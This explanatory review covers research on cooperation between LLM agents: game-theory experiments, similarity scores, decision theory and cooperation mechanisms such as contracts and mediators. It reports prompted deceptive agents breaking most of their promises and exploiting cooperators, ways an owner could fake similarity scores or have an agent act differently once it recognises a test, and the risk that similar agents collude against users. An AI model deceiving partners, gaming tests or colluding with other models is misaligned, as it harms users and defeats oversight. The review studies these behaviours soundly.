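*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied messages in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma between copies of Google's Gemma 3 model. The program reversed an agent's chosen action 10% of the time, so its partner could not tell whether a defection was deliberate. Each agent wrote a message after choosing its action, and its partner read the message before the next round. An agent could therefore use the message to explain a defection or propose a fresh start.

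The prompt gave each agent one of three characters. Neutral agents received no special instruction. The prompt described benevolent agents as caring about their partner's payoff as much as their own and not wanting to deceive. It described deceptive agents as caring more about their own payoff and being free to mislead.

In one game without messages between neutral agents, one agent defected in round 6 to test the other. They then kept retaliating out of step, and by round 20 both were defecting permanently. In a game with messages, both agents defected for two rounds, then one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate again, and both did. Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

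Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about 0.5 bits of information about the sender's next action, where 1 bit would be enough to predict a choice between two equally likely options with certainty. Messages from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits, and these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

The researchers also report that the model's internal state distinguished planned lies from promises that failed only because the program reversed the action, while the deceptive agents' written reasoning did not. However, they recorded the internal state just as the agent was stating its action, when that state would very likely reveal which action the agent was about to name. The result is therefore weak evidence of a separate intention to deceive.

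To find out which characters would survive in a large population, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a standard model of selection. If xᵢ is the share of type i, it changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the population).

They estimated the payoffs per round from the games:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
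| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earn less than the other two types against every kind of partner, so their share of the population shrinks whatever the initial mix. In a population of 90% benevolent and 10% deceptive agents, for example, the benevolent earn 1.88 on average and the deceptive 1.61. To allow for chance, the researchers recalculated the payoffs 2,000 times from resampled games. With messages, deceivers died out and a fully benevolent population was stable in 70% of these calculations, while without messages a fully deceptive population was stable in 26%. The researchers did not simulate an evolving population of agents, and each pairing played only 15 games.

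Messages had the opposite effect in a game for four. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Harvesters shared the apples equally and cleaners got none, but if too few agents cleaned, the apples stopped growing. The researchers placed one deceptive agent among three others and measured the average payoff per round:

| Group | Deceiver, without → with messages | Each other agent, without → with messages |
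|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents** | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents** | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 |

The deceiver had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often when they could talk, which produced more apples for the deceiver to take. But a neutral newcomer among three benevolent agents earned less with messages (1.50) than without them (4.03).

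Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to whether agents can withhold the benefits of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheated agent can defect against the cheater, but in the harvesting game, agents can punish the deceiver only by letting the waste build up, which would hurt them all. However, the prompts listed who had harvested and who had cleaned in earlier rounds, so the other agents had evidence of the broken promises. Agents better at comparing promises with actions might have been harder to exploit.

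### Tilli's objection to toy games

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that such experiments can show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Tilli argues that wording and training data about famous games can influence the results. Results from simple games may not generalise to complex situations, but in complex situations it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Current agents often pursue goals so poorly that their cooperation may not reflect any strategy, so researchers who take it as a sign of safety may be falsely reassured.

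Without messages, Qwen agents kept leaving the better action in Harmony, a clear example of weak goal pursuit. Messages may have raised their joint cooperation only by helping them stick to one action, rather than by making them more willing to cooperate.

The studies only partly address the other problems. Lorè and colleagues did not name their games and used six presentations, which let them measure how much wording mattered. Buscemi and colleagues used the classic story of two arrested suspects for their Prisoner's Dilemma, and their Snowdrift and Harmony stories pointed out the cooperative choice. None of the three studies checked whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

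Tilli proposes studying single properties of agents instead. Researchers would find out how a property affects the outcome of interactions, and separately measure how far a given agent has it, using many different tasks. A workshop in 2025 produced the initial list, which Tilli groups into five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples of properties |
|---|---|
| **Basic motives** | Altruism, spite, how much the agent values later rewards |
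| **Modelling itself and others** | Predicting others' responses, judging whom to trust |
| **Communication and commitments** | Credibility, keeping commitments, deception, coercion |
| **Norms** | Following norms, punishing those who break them |
| **Strategy** | Consistency, pursuing goals, resisting exploitation |

The list includes properties that may be dangerous, and Tilli does not say which are desirable. Tilli also accepts that simulated games can test predictions about what a property does.

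The study of deceivers comes close to that use. It varied the agents' willingness to deceive and found that the effect depended on whether partners could withhold cooperation. But it set that willingness with two sentences in a prompt, and an agent that had learned to deceive in training might do it more skilfully.

There is also some evidence that behaviour in toy games predicts behaviour in more realistic work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six economic games. They then had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that made more effort in a version of the Weakest Link game wrote more accurate reports, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for general ability and other factors. But those teams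 had a common goal, so the result is weaker evidence about agents whose owners want different things.

The three studies of messages used small or older models. Shi and colleagues ran ten-round announcement games with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the results suggest that stronger models take a partner's record into account. As the Claude agents in Public Goods began to act as they had announced, their average trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 4.19 out of 5.

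Tilli uses "credibility" to mean the ability to make others believe a true message, for example by sending a costly signal or giving up an option. None of these experiments could measure it, because every message was free and no agent could put anything at risk to back up its message.

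## Similarity scores as a signal to cooperate

An agent with nothing to put at risk may still have reason to trust its partner, because both may run on the same model. People almost never meet a partner this similar to themselves. Two agents may share a model because only a few models are among the best at any time, and many owners choose one of them. The agents may also share the software built around the model, and even rival companies train their models on overlapping text.

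### Whether to cooperate with a copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies face the same problem and reason in the same way, so they will almost certainly make the same choice. The agent can therefore expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

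Evidential decision theory recommends this reasoning because it ranks actions by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it had chosen them. Cooperating can be better even when the match is imperfect. If the partner makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended a similar idea, which he called superrationality. He argued that fully rational players in identical positions will all reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everybody gives it.

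Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Whatever the copy does, the agent earns more by defecting. A causal theorist admits that two copies who reason this way get 1 each, but replies that neither could have done better by changing only its own choice.

Causal theorists often support their view with medical examples. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and a tendency to wake up late. Getting up early to protect your heart would be a mistake, because it would be evidence that you lack the gene but wouldn't lower your risk. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates with a copy makes the same mistake, because cooperating gives it evidence that its partner will cooperate but reduces its own points.

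The comparison is less convincing for software. The gene causes heart attacks regardless of how anyone reasons about when to get up, whereas two copies of a program get the same result because they go through the same reasoning. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent therefore decides which answer the shared reasoning should produce. The theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy but gives no reason to get up early for the sake of your heart. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. It is also unclear how much reasoning two real agents share when they run on the same model but have different instructions.

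### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without settling this dispute. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) explains that two players who both submit CliqueBot are in equilibrium. If one submits a defecting program instead, the codes no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns 1 instead of 3. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because the choice of program changes what the partner does.

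CliqueBot is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a version written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Both papers describe programs that instead look for a proof that their partner will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs can find these proofs about each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

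A program could also run its partner's code to see what the partner does, but the partner might run the first program's code in turn, and so on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by sometimes acting without running anything. If they do so 10% of the time, the chain ends after ten runs on average. With three players, each run would start 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of runs could grow without limit.

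Agents that can read each other's code still may not cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. Full access to a partner's code is also rare, and a neural network that had it would need to process another network at least as large as itself.

### A number in place of the code

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues gave each agent, in place of the code, a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. In their main example, each owner sets a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the difference reported to it is no higher. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The payoffs are as above, except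 that a lone defector gets 4.

If both owners set a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3 points. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap of 0.1 raises both reports, so its own agent defects 20% of the time and the partner 10%. The owner gains 1 point each time its agent defects and loses 3 each time the partner does. On average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so its payoff falls to 2.9.

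Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how different two agents are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can, provided the measure is suitable. A score that is always the same adds no new equilibria. Neural networks that started with random settings usually learned to defect. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

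In this game, an owner who lowers the threshold changes the score its partner sees, so a causal reasoner has a reason not to lower it. That reason disappears if the score is fixed before the agents choose, because an agent that reads "90% similar" and defects doesn't lower the score its partner has already read. Whether the agent should cooperate then depends on whether evidential or causal reasoning is right.

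### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a score of this second kind. They described a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told the model to maximise its own points. They then told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They defined similarity as how alike the two agents' reasoning is on the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent saw the same information. The model answered ten times at each score, each time giving a probability for each action.

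When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a similarity score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose almost at random throughout, though it cooperated slightly more as the score rose.

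The models' written reasoning helps explain these differences. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that its partner had a 40% chance of copying its choice and would otherwise defect. Cooperating would then earn 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting would earn 1, so Qwen defected. Under this assumption, cooperation is worthwhile above 50%. In one answer at 80%, Claude instead calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which follows if a partner that doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Cooperation is then worthwhile only above 75%. So two models can both reason evidentially and still respond differently to a score of 60%, because the score doesn't specify what a partner does when it doesn't make the same choice.

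GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally even at a similarity score of 100%. It argued that defecting was better whatever its partner did, and that a partner that reasoned the same way would notice this too. Claude made the same argument at that score. Both models accepted that the two players would make the same choice, but neither compared the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the models gave. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more that way. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, reached a compatible conclusion from more than 200,000 decisions by seven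 models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted with more apparent regard for the welfare of agents from their own model family than for the welfare of other agents. If a model does care about its partner's payoff, that can give it a separate reason to cooperate, even if it reasons causally.

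The nine models included several small or inexpensive ones, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with more favourable views of evidential decision theory.

### When cooperation is stable

Kundu and colleagues turned the most common line of reasoning into a definition. In an ordinary equilibrium, each agent asks what it would gain by changing its strategy while its partner's stays the same. In a similarity equilibrium, it assumes that its partner would make the same change with probability b and would otherwise carry on as before. If u gives an agent's payoff from its own strategy and its partner's, in that order, then both agents playing s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

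u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b s′ + (1 − b) s).

When b is 0, this is the ordinary definition. When b is 1, both agents always move together, so only the strategy that is best for both to use can meet the definition.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and, for now, that agents consider only outright switches between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each earns 3. An agent that switches to defecting earns 1 if its partner also switches, which happens with probability b, and 5 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b, which is no better than 3 when b is at least 1/2. If both defect, each earns 1. An agent that switches to cooperating expects 3b, which is no better than 1 when b is at most 1/3.

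The definition also covers agents that switch only some of the time, which changes the answer. Suppose both agents cooperate, and one considers defecting in 1% of games. Its partner may start doing the same, but each chooses its games separately, so they will rarely defect in the same game. Each time the agent defects, its payoff rises by 2, and each time its partner defects, its payoff falls by 3. Defecting occasionally therefore benefits the agent if 3b is less than 2. If both agents start out defecting, an occasional act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1, while one from its partner raises it by 4, so cooperating occasionally benefits the agent if 4b is greater than 1.

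| | Outright switches only | Occasional switches too |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation is stable** | from b = 1/2 | from b = 2/3 |
| **Mutual defection is stable** | up to b = 1/3 | up to b = 1/4 |

When the similarity b is between 1/4 and 2/3, agents that consider every option settle on cooperating with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). At a similarity of 1/2, for example, they cooperate two thirds of the time.

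The experiment used simpler payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting always raises an agent's payoff by 1, and its partner's defection always lowers it by 2, so both thresholds are 50% whichever switches the agent considers. Gemini at its highest reasoning setting switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at that score, as the theory predicts. The researchers also raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, and the payoff for defecting alone to 6 and then 11. These changes lower the predicted threshold to 20% and then 10%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of between 10% and 30%.

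The theory predicted the models' behaviour less well with three players. In a Public Goods game like the one described earlier, an agent that gives 1 point has a net loss of half a point, and it gains half a point from each partner that also gives. The similarity threshold for contributing is again 50%. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a similarity of 50%, both partners would follow only a quarter of the time. That may explain the models' hesitation but doesn't justify it, because one partner who follows is enough to make up for the half-point loss.

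Kundu and colleagues offer the definition to describe how models reason, and leave open whether an ideal agent would reason that way. A causal reasoner would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of b.

### What the scores measured

In the next experiment, the prompt named a test on which the score was supposedly based. The ten tests covered subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality, expert knowledge and decision theory. The researchers expected the relevant tests to affect cooperation more, but the choice of test made little difference. In two of the tests, an outside process assigned the agents the results of coin tosses or dice rolls, so a match was pure chance. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when those scores were high. The scores had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma overall, but at 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

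The prompt was partly responsible for this cooperation. After describing the coin tosses, it still stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar and that this meant the two reasoned alike. A model that cooperated may have believed that statement without thinking that coin tosses measure anything. However, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The wording of the score also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%.

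The researchers then calculated real scores for five of the models from their answers to 150 questions per test, and had the models play each other. In this game, cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives its partner 2, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative choices. That share was 73% with scores from moral questions, 71% with scores from a personality test and 43% with scores from decision-theory problems. It was under 2% with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers rarely agreed.

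In another version, each model read its partner's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity itself. Even for Humanity's Last Exam, the models rated each other as highly similar, and cooperation rose to 62%. The estimates depended much more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. They were lower when the judge saw only answers, so the models seem to have taken a familiar way of explaining things as a sign of similar decisions. With estimated scores, 40% to 80% of choices were cooperative, ranking the method from fourth to first among the cooperation mechanisms the researchers compared.

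It is hard to tell whether the models overrated their similarity. Two agents could disagree about hard mathematics and still make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agreement can be just as uninformative, because agents that answer two-option questions at random agree half the time, and some of the moral questions were as easy as whether a lifeguard should save someone struggling in the water.

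Even perfect agreement would not establish b in the equation, the chance that the partner would change its choice if the agent did. Two unrelated programs that always defect will agree in every game, but if an owner rewrote one to cooperate, the other would keep defecting.

### How a defector profits from a high score

GPT-5.4 mini behaved much like such a program, and its partners probably lost points as a result. When the models judged one another only by their explanations on the personality test, the average payoff was 1.80, which means that exactly four fifths of all choices among the five models were cooperative. If GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting, as it had at every score before, that was the highest share possible, so the other four must have cooperated every time, even with GPT-5.4 mini. It would then have earned 3 points from each of them and left them with 0, without having to pretend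 to be like them.

An owner could also make a similarity score misleading on purpose. It could run its agent on a popular model, let it take the tests honestly, and then instruct it to defect whenever the reported similarity was high. The score would be accurate for the model but misleading about the agent. Where agents judge similarity for themselves, the owner could have its agent imitate the partner's style of explanation. The owner could also make up a score.

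Answers to a test begin as a cue, because nobody gives them to win a stranger's cooperation. Once a high score brings cooperation, owners have a reason to produce whatever answers raise it, just as a dog that can't fight benefits from baring its teeth. A dishonest agent can look similar as easily as an honest one, so the score becomes as easy to fake as a promise. To prevent this, an independent tester would have to examine the whole agent, including its instructions, in decisions like the one it is about to face. The agent must also be unable to tell when it is being tested, or it could cooperate only during tests.

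Accurate scores carry a different risk. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or others. The reasoning that leads two copies to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also lead two similar sellers to keep prices high.

### Likeness inferred from past play

*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that inferred from behaviour how similar they were to each other. In simple social dilemmas where classical theory predicts mutual defection, agents consistently settled into stable cooperation when they planned their moves.

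In Meulemans and colleagues' explanation, language models predict their own future actions along with everything else and are uncertain how they will decide, whereas classical game theory treats an agent's choice as independent of everything it is trying to predict. While a model deliberates, its leaning towards cooperation is evidence about what kind of agent it is, and so about what a similar partner will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which laid out the theory behind this work, sums up the assumption as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations." The researchers call the resulting stable outcome an embedded equilibrium.

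A record of play could help an agent judge whether its partner decides exactly as it does. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is such a copy, and that any other partner would match each of its choices half the time. Every match then doubles the odds that the partner is a copy, so five matches raise them from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. A single mismatch would rule out an exact copy. If any sensible agent would have made the same five choices, however, the matches would be almost no evidence that the partner is a copy.

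In an appendix, Kundu and colleagues compare their design with Meulemans's. Meulemans's agents saw either the complete history of their games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same scripted opponents. Both records come from games, so they are more relevant than a personality test. But an agent that has seen its whole history with a partner may cooperate for reasons other than similarity, such as having learned that this partner returns cooperation. That explanation is less likely when the agents see only games against scripted opponents, because they have no shared history. Kundu's agents saw only a number, which kept them from building a detailed picture of their partner but also left them unable to check whether the number was meaningful.

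A history of cooperation is harder to fake than a set of test answers, because an agent has to pass up chances to defect while building it. But if the early games had small stakes, the agent could gain more from one betrayal in a much larger game than it gave up by cooperating.

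## CoopEval: reputation, mediation and contracts compared

Agents do not need to know much about a partner if the rules of their interaction make cheating unprofitable. Rules or services that do this are called cooperation mechanisms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of these mechanisms, using the same models and games for each. Kundu and colleagues later added similarity scores to the comparison.

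The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Told to maximise their own points, they made more than 50,000 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by dropping to 4, and the same reasoning leads both to name 2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

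### What each mechanism adds

| Mechanism | What an agent learns about its partner | What it can bind itself to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | What the partner did in their last three rounds together | Nothing |
| **Simple reputation** | What the partner did in its last three rounds, with other agents | Nothing |
| **Fuller reputation** | The same, plus what those other agents had done before, and so on | Nothing |
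| **Mediation** | Nothing directly, only how a mediator will act for those who delegate | Let the mediator choose its action |
| **Contract** | That the partner has signed, and so what each action will earn it | Pay or receive points depending on its action |

When two agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each can cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. The first to defect gains 2 points once but loses 2 in every later round. In CoopEval, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which means four more on average, so a defector would gain 2 points and lose 8. With reputation, new partners have to punish the defector after reading its record.

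A well-designed mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 3 and refusing earns at most 1. If the partner does not delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator t points. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − t, so cooperating is better when t is above 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. With a payment of 3, the game becomes:

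| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Agents in the announcement games could break their promises without penalty. Tewolde and colleagues don't count messages that are free to send as a cooperation mechanism. In CoopEval, a signed contract is believable because the program running the game collects the payment. Between real agents, someone would have to establish who defected and collect the payment.

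The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all voted for the proposals they approved of, and the program picked the proposal with the most votes, breaking any ties. A contract took effect only if everyone then signed it. If the agents had been free to choose among all the proposals, they would have faced the same problem as players of the lever game.

### One theorem, very different scores

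Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four families of mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. If every player prefers a given outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism makes that outcome's payoffs achievable in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The guarantee is weaker for simple reputation, and for any version with limited memory like those in the experiment, because the equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict that agents will cooperate.

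The scores below run from 0, the payoff when all defect, to 1, the payoff when all cooperate:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Fuller reputation** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not run |
| **Simple reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not run |
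| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts led almost entirely because of their results in the Public Goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77, and repetition beat both in the Trust Game. Mediation trailed partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. Contracts could also leave an agent worse off than if everyone had defected. Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts in the Public Goods game, where universal defection would have given it 1 point, although this result varied widely between runs.

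### What selection changed

People may copy or choose the agents that get the highest payoffs. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let those with higher payoffs spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, this process eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it brought cooperation close to the maximum.

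Selection in this simulation changed how common each model was without any model learning, so the rise from 0.587 to 0.992 shows that the models that did best under repetition also cooperated well with each other. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, once the partners it had profited from had become rarer. None of the agents was built to exploit the mechanisms, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future work.

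CoopEval could not run its selection simulation for reputation, where partners change every round. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes, applied selection to a game with reputations. Twelve copies of one model decided how much to give each other, each following a strategy it had written in a sentence. The higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over the generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. So selection can reduce cooperation even when agents can see each other's records.

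### Why reputation did badly

Fuller reputation helped agents the least, even though it gave them the most information about their partners. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting a partner's history.

Suppose Ann meets Ben, who defected against Carl in his last round after Carl had cheated someone. If Ann holds every defection against an agent, she will defect against Ben. Under a norm called standing, punishing a cheat does not harm a good reputation, so she should cooperate. If she defects and her next partner follows the standing norm, that partner will count her as a cheat. One justified punishment can then spread distrust through the group. A record of past play, like a word, therefore works as a signal only if agents share a convention for reading it.

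The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of it expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. But misread records can't explain all of the failure, because every model except the two Geminis defected at least half the time in the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, before any records existed. A missing norm could still contribute, since a good record is worth little if nobody knows how others will read it. However, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also defected often in the first round under repetition, so they may have found these games difficult.

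Clutter in the prompt is another possible cause. The prompt listed an agent's past rounds and, nested under each, the earlier rounds of its partner, so the same match could appear several times. When Tewolde and colleagues shortened the histories from three rounds to two in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figure for fuller reputation rose from 0.36 to 0.54, slightly above the 0.49 for simple reputation. But lengthening them to four rounds also raised it, to 0.41, so the effect of length was uneven. The long records did no harm in a Stag Hunt, where agents with fuller reputation averaged 4.89 points out of 5, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts.

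The content of an agent's history may matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. One model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92% when it saw two past rounds to 21% when it saw eighty. When the researchers kept the prompt equally long but replaced the history with invented cooperative rounds, much of the cooperation returned. The agents were apparently reacting to old defections that remained in the prompt.

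### Giving the agents a shared meaning

CoopEval did not test a version of reputation with a stated norm. The closest experiment is by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In each round a donor could give up 1 point so that a recipient gained 5, and no pair met twice. In some conditions, the recipient then sent everyone a 1 or a 0 about the donor. The researchers either left these symbols unexplained or told all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. In another condition, recipients wrote messages in a chosen tone, such as praise or criticism. The table shows how often donors gave:

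| Model | No messages | 1 or 0, unexplained | 1 or 0, explained | Written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning** | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
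| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% |

Explaining the symbols raised average giving from 43% to 77%. One o4-mini agent had refused to give, reasoning that signals without an agreed interpretation could not enforce reciprocity. The symbols were equally short in both conditions, so clutter can't account for the difference. This result is good evidence that a missing convention can undermine reputation, although the explanation covered only what the symbols meant, not which conduct deserved a 1. The result also makes CoopEval's comparison look uneven, because its agents could vote on a mediator or a contract but had no way to agree on how to read a record.

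Models may also bring norms of their own. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) infers a model's norm by asking it to judge many versions of the same situation and combining its answers. Researchers could use this method to check whether mixed groups fail most when their members' norms differ. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that stable cooperation in group games requires agents to help only when everyone in the group has a good reputation, and that current models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations.

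CoopEval's program recorded every action correctly, but participants in an open market might lie. When Zhu and colleagues let donors report their own actions, DeepSeek with reasoning always told the truth, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 15% of the time. Recipients still sent their own reports, and most models kept cooperating. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that RepuNet, a system in which agents update each other's reputations after every meeting, kept cooperation from collapsing. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet started with some altruistic agents.

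### Stronger reasoning, less cooperation

Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in which stronger reasoning reduced cooperation. Li and Shirado found that models optimised for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that such models became free-riders in Public Goods games. But in CoopEval, recent models defected in single games whether or not they reasoned.

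Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives. None of the four reasoning models in the lower half of the table gave anything without messages, but with written messages they gave 69% to 100% of the time. The researchers also varied how much a point in the next round was worth relative to a point now. In theory, giving can benefit the donor only if that value is at least 1/5, the points the donor loses divided by the points the recipient gains. DeepSeek with reasoning never gave at a value of 0.1, gave 80% of the time at 0.5, and always gave at 0.99. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time at all three values, including 0.1, where giving could not benefit it.

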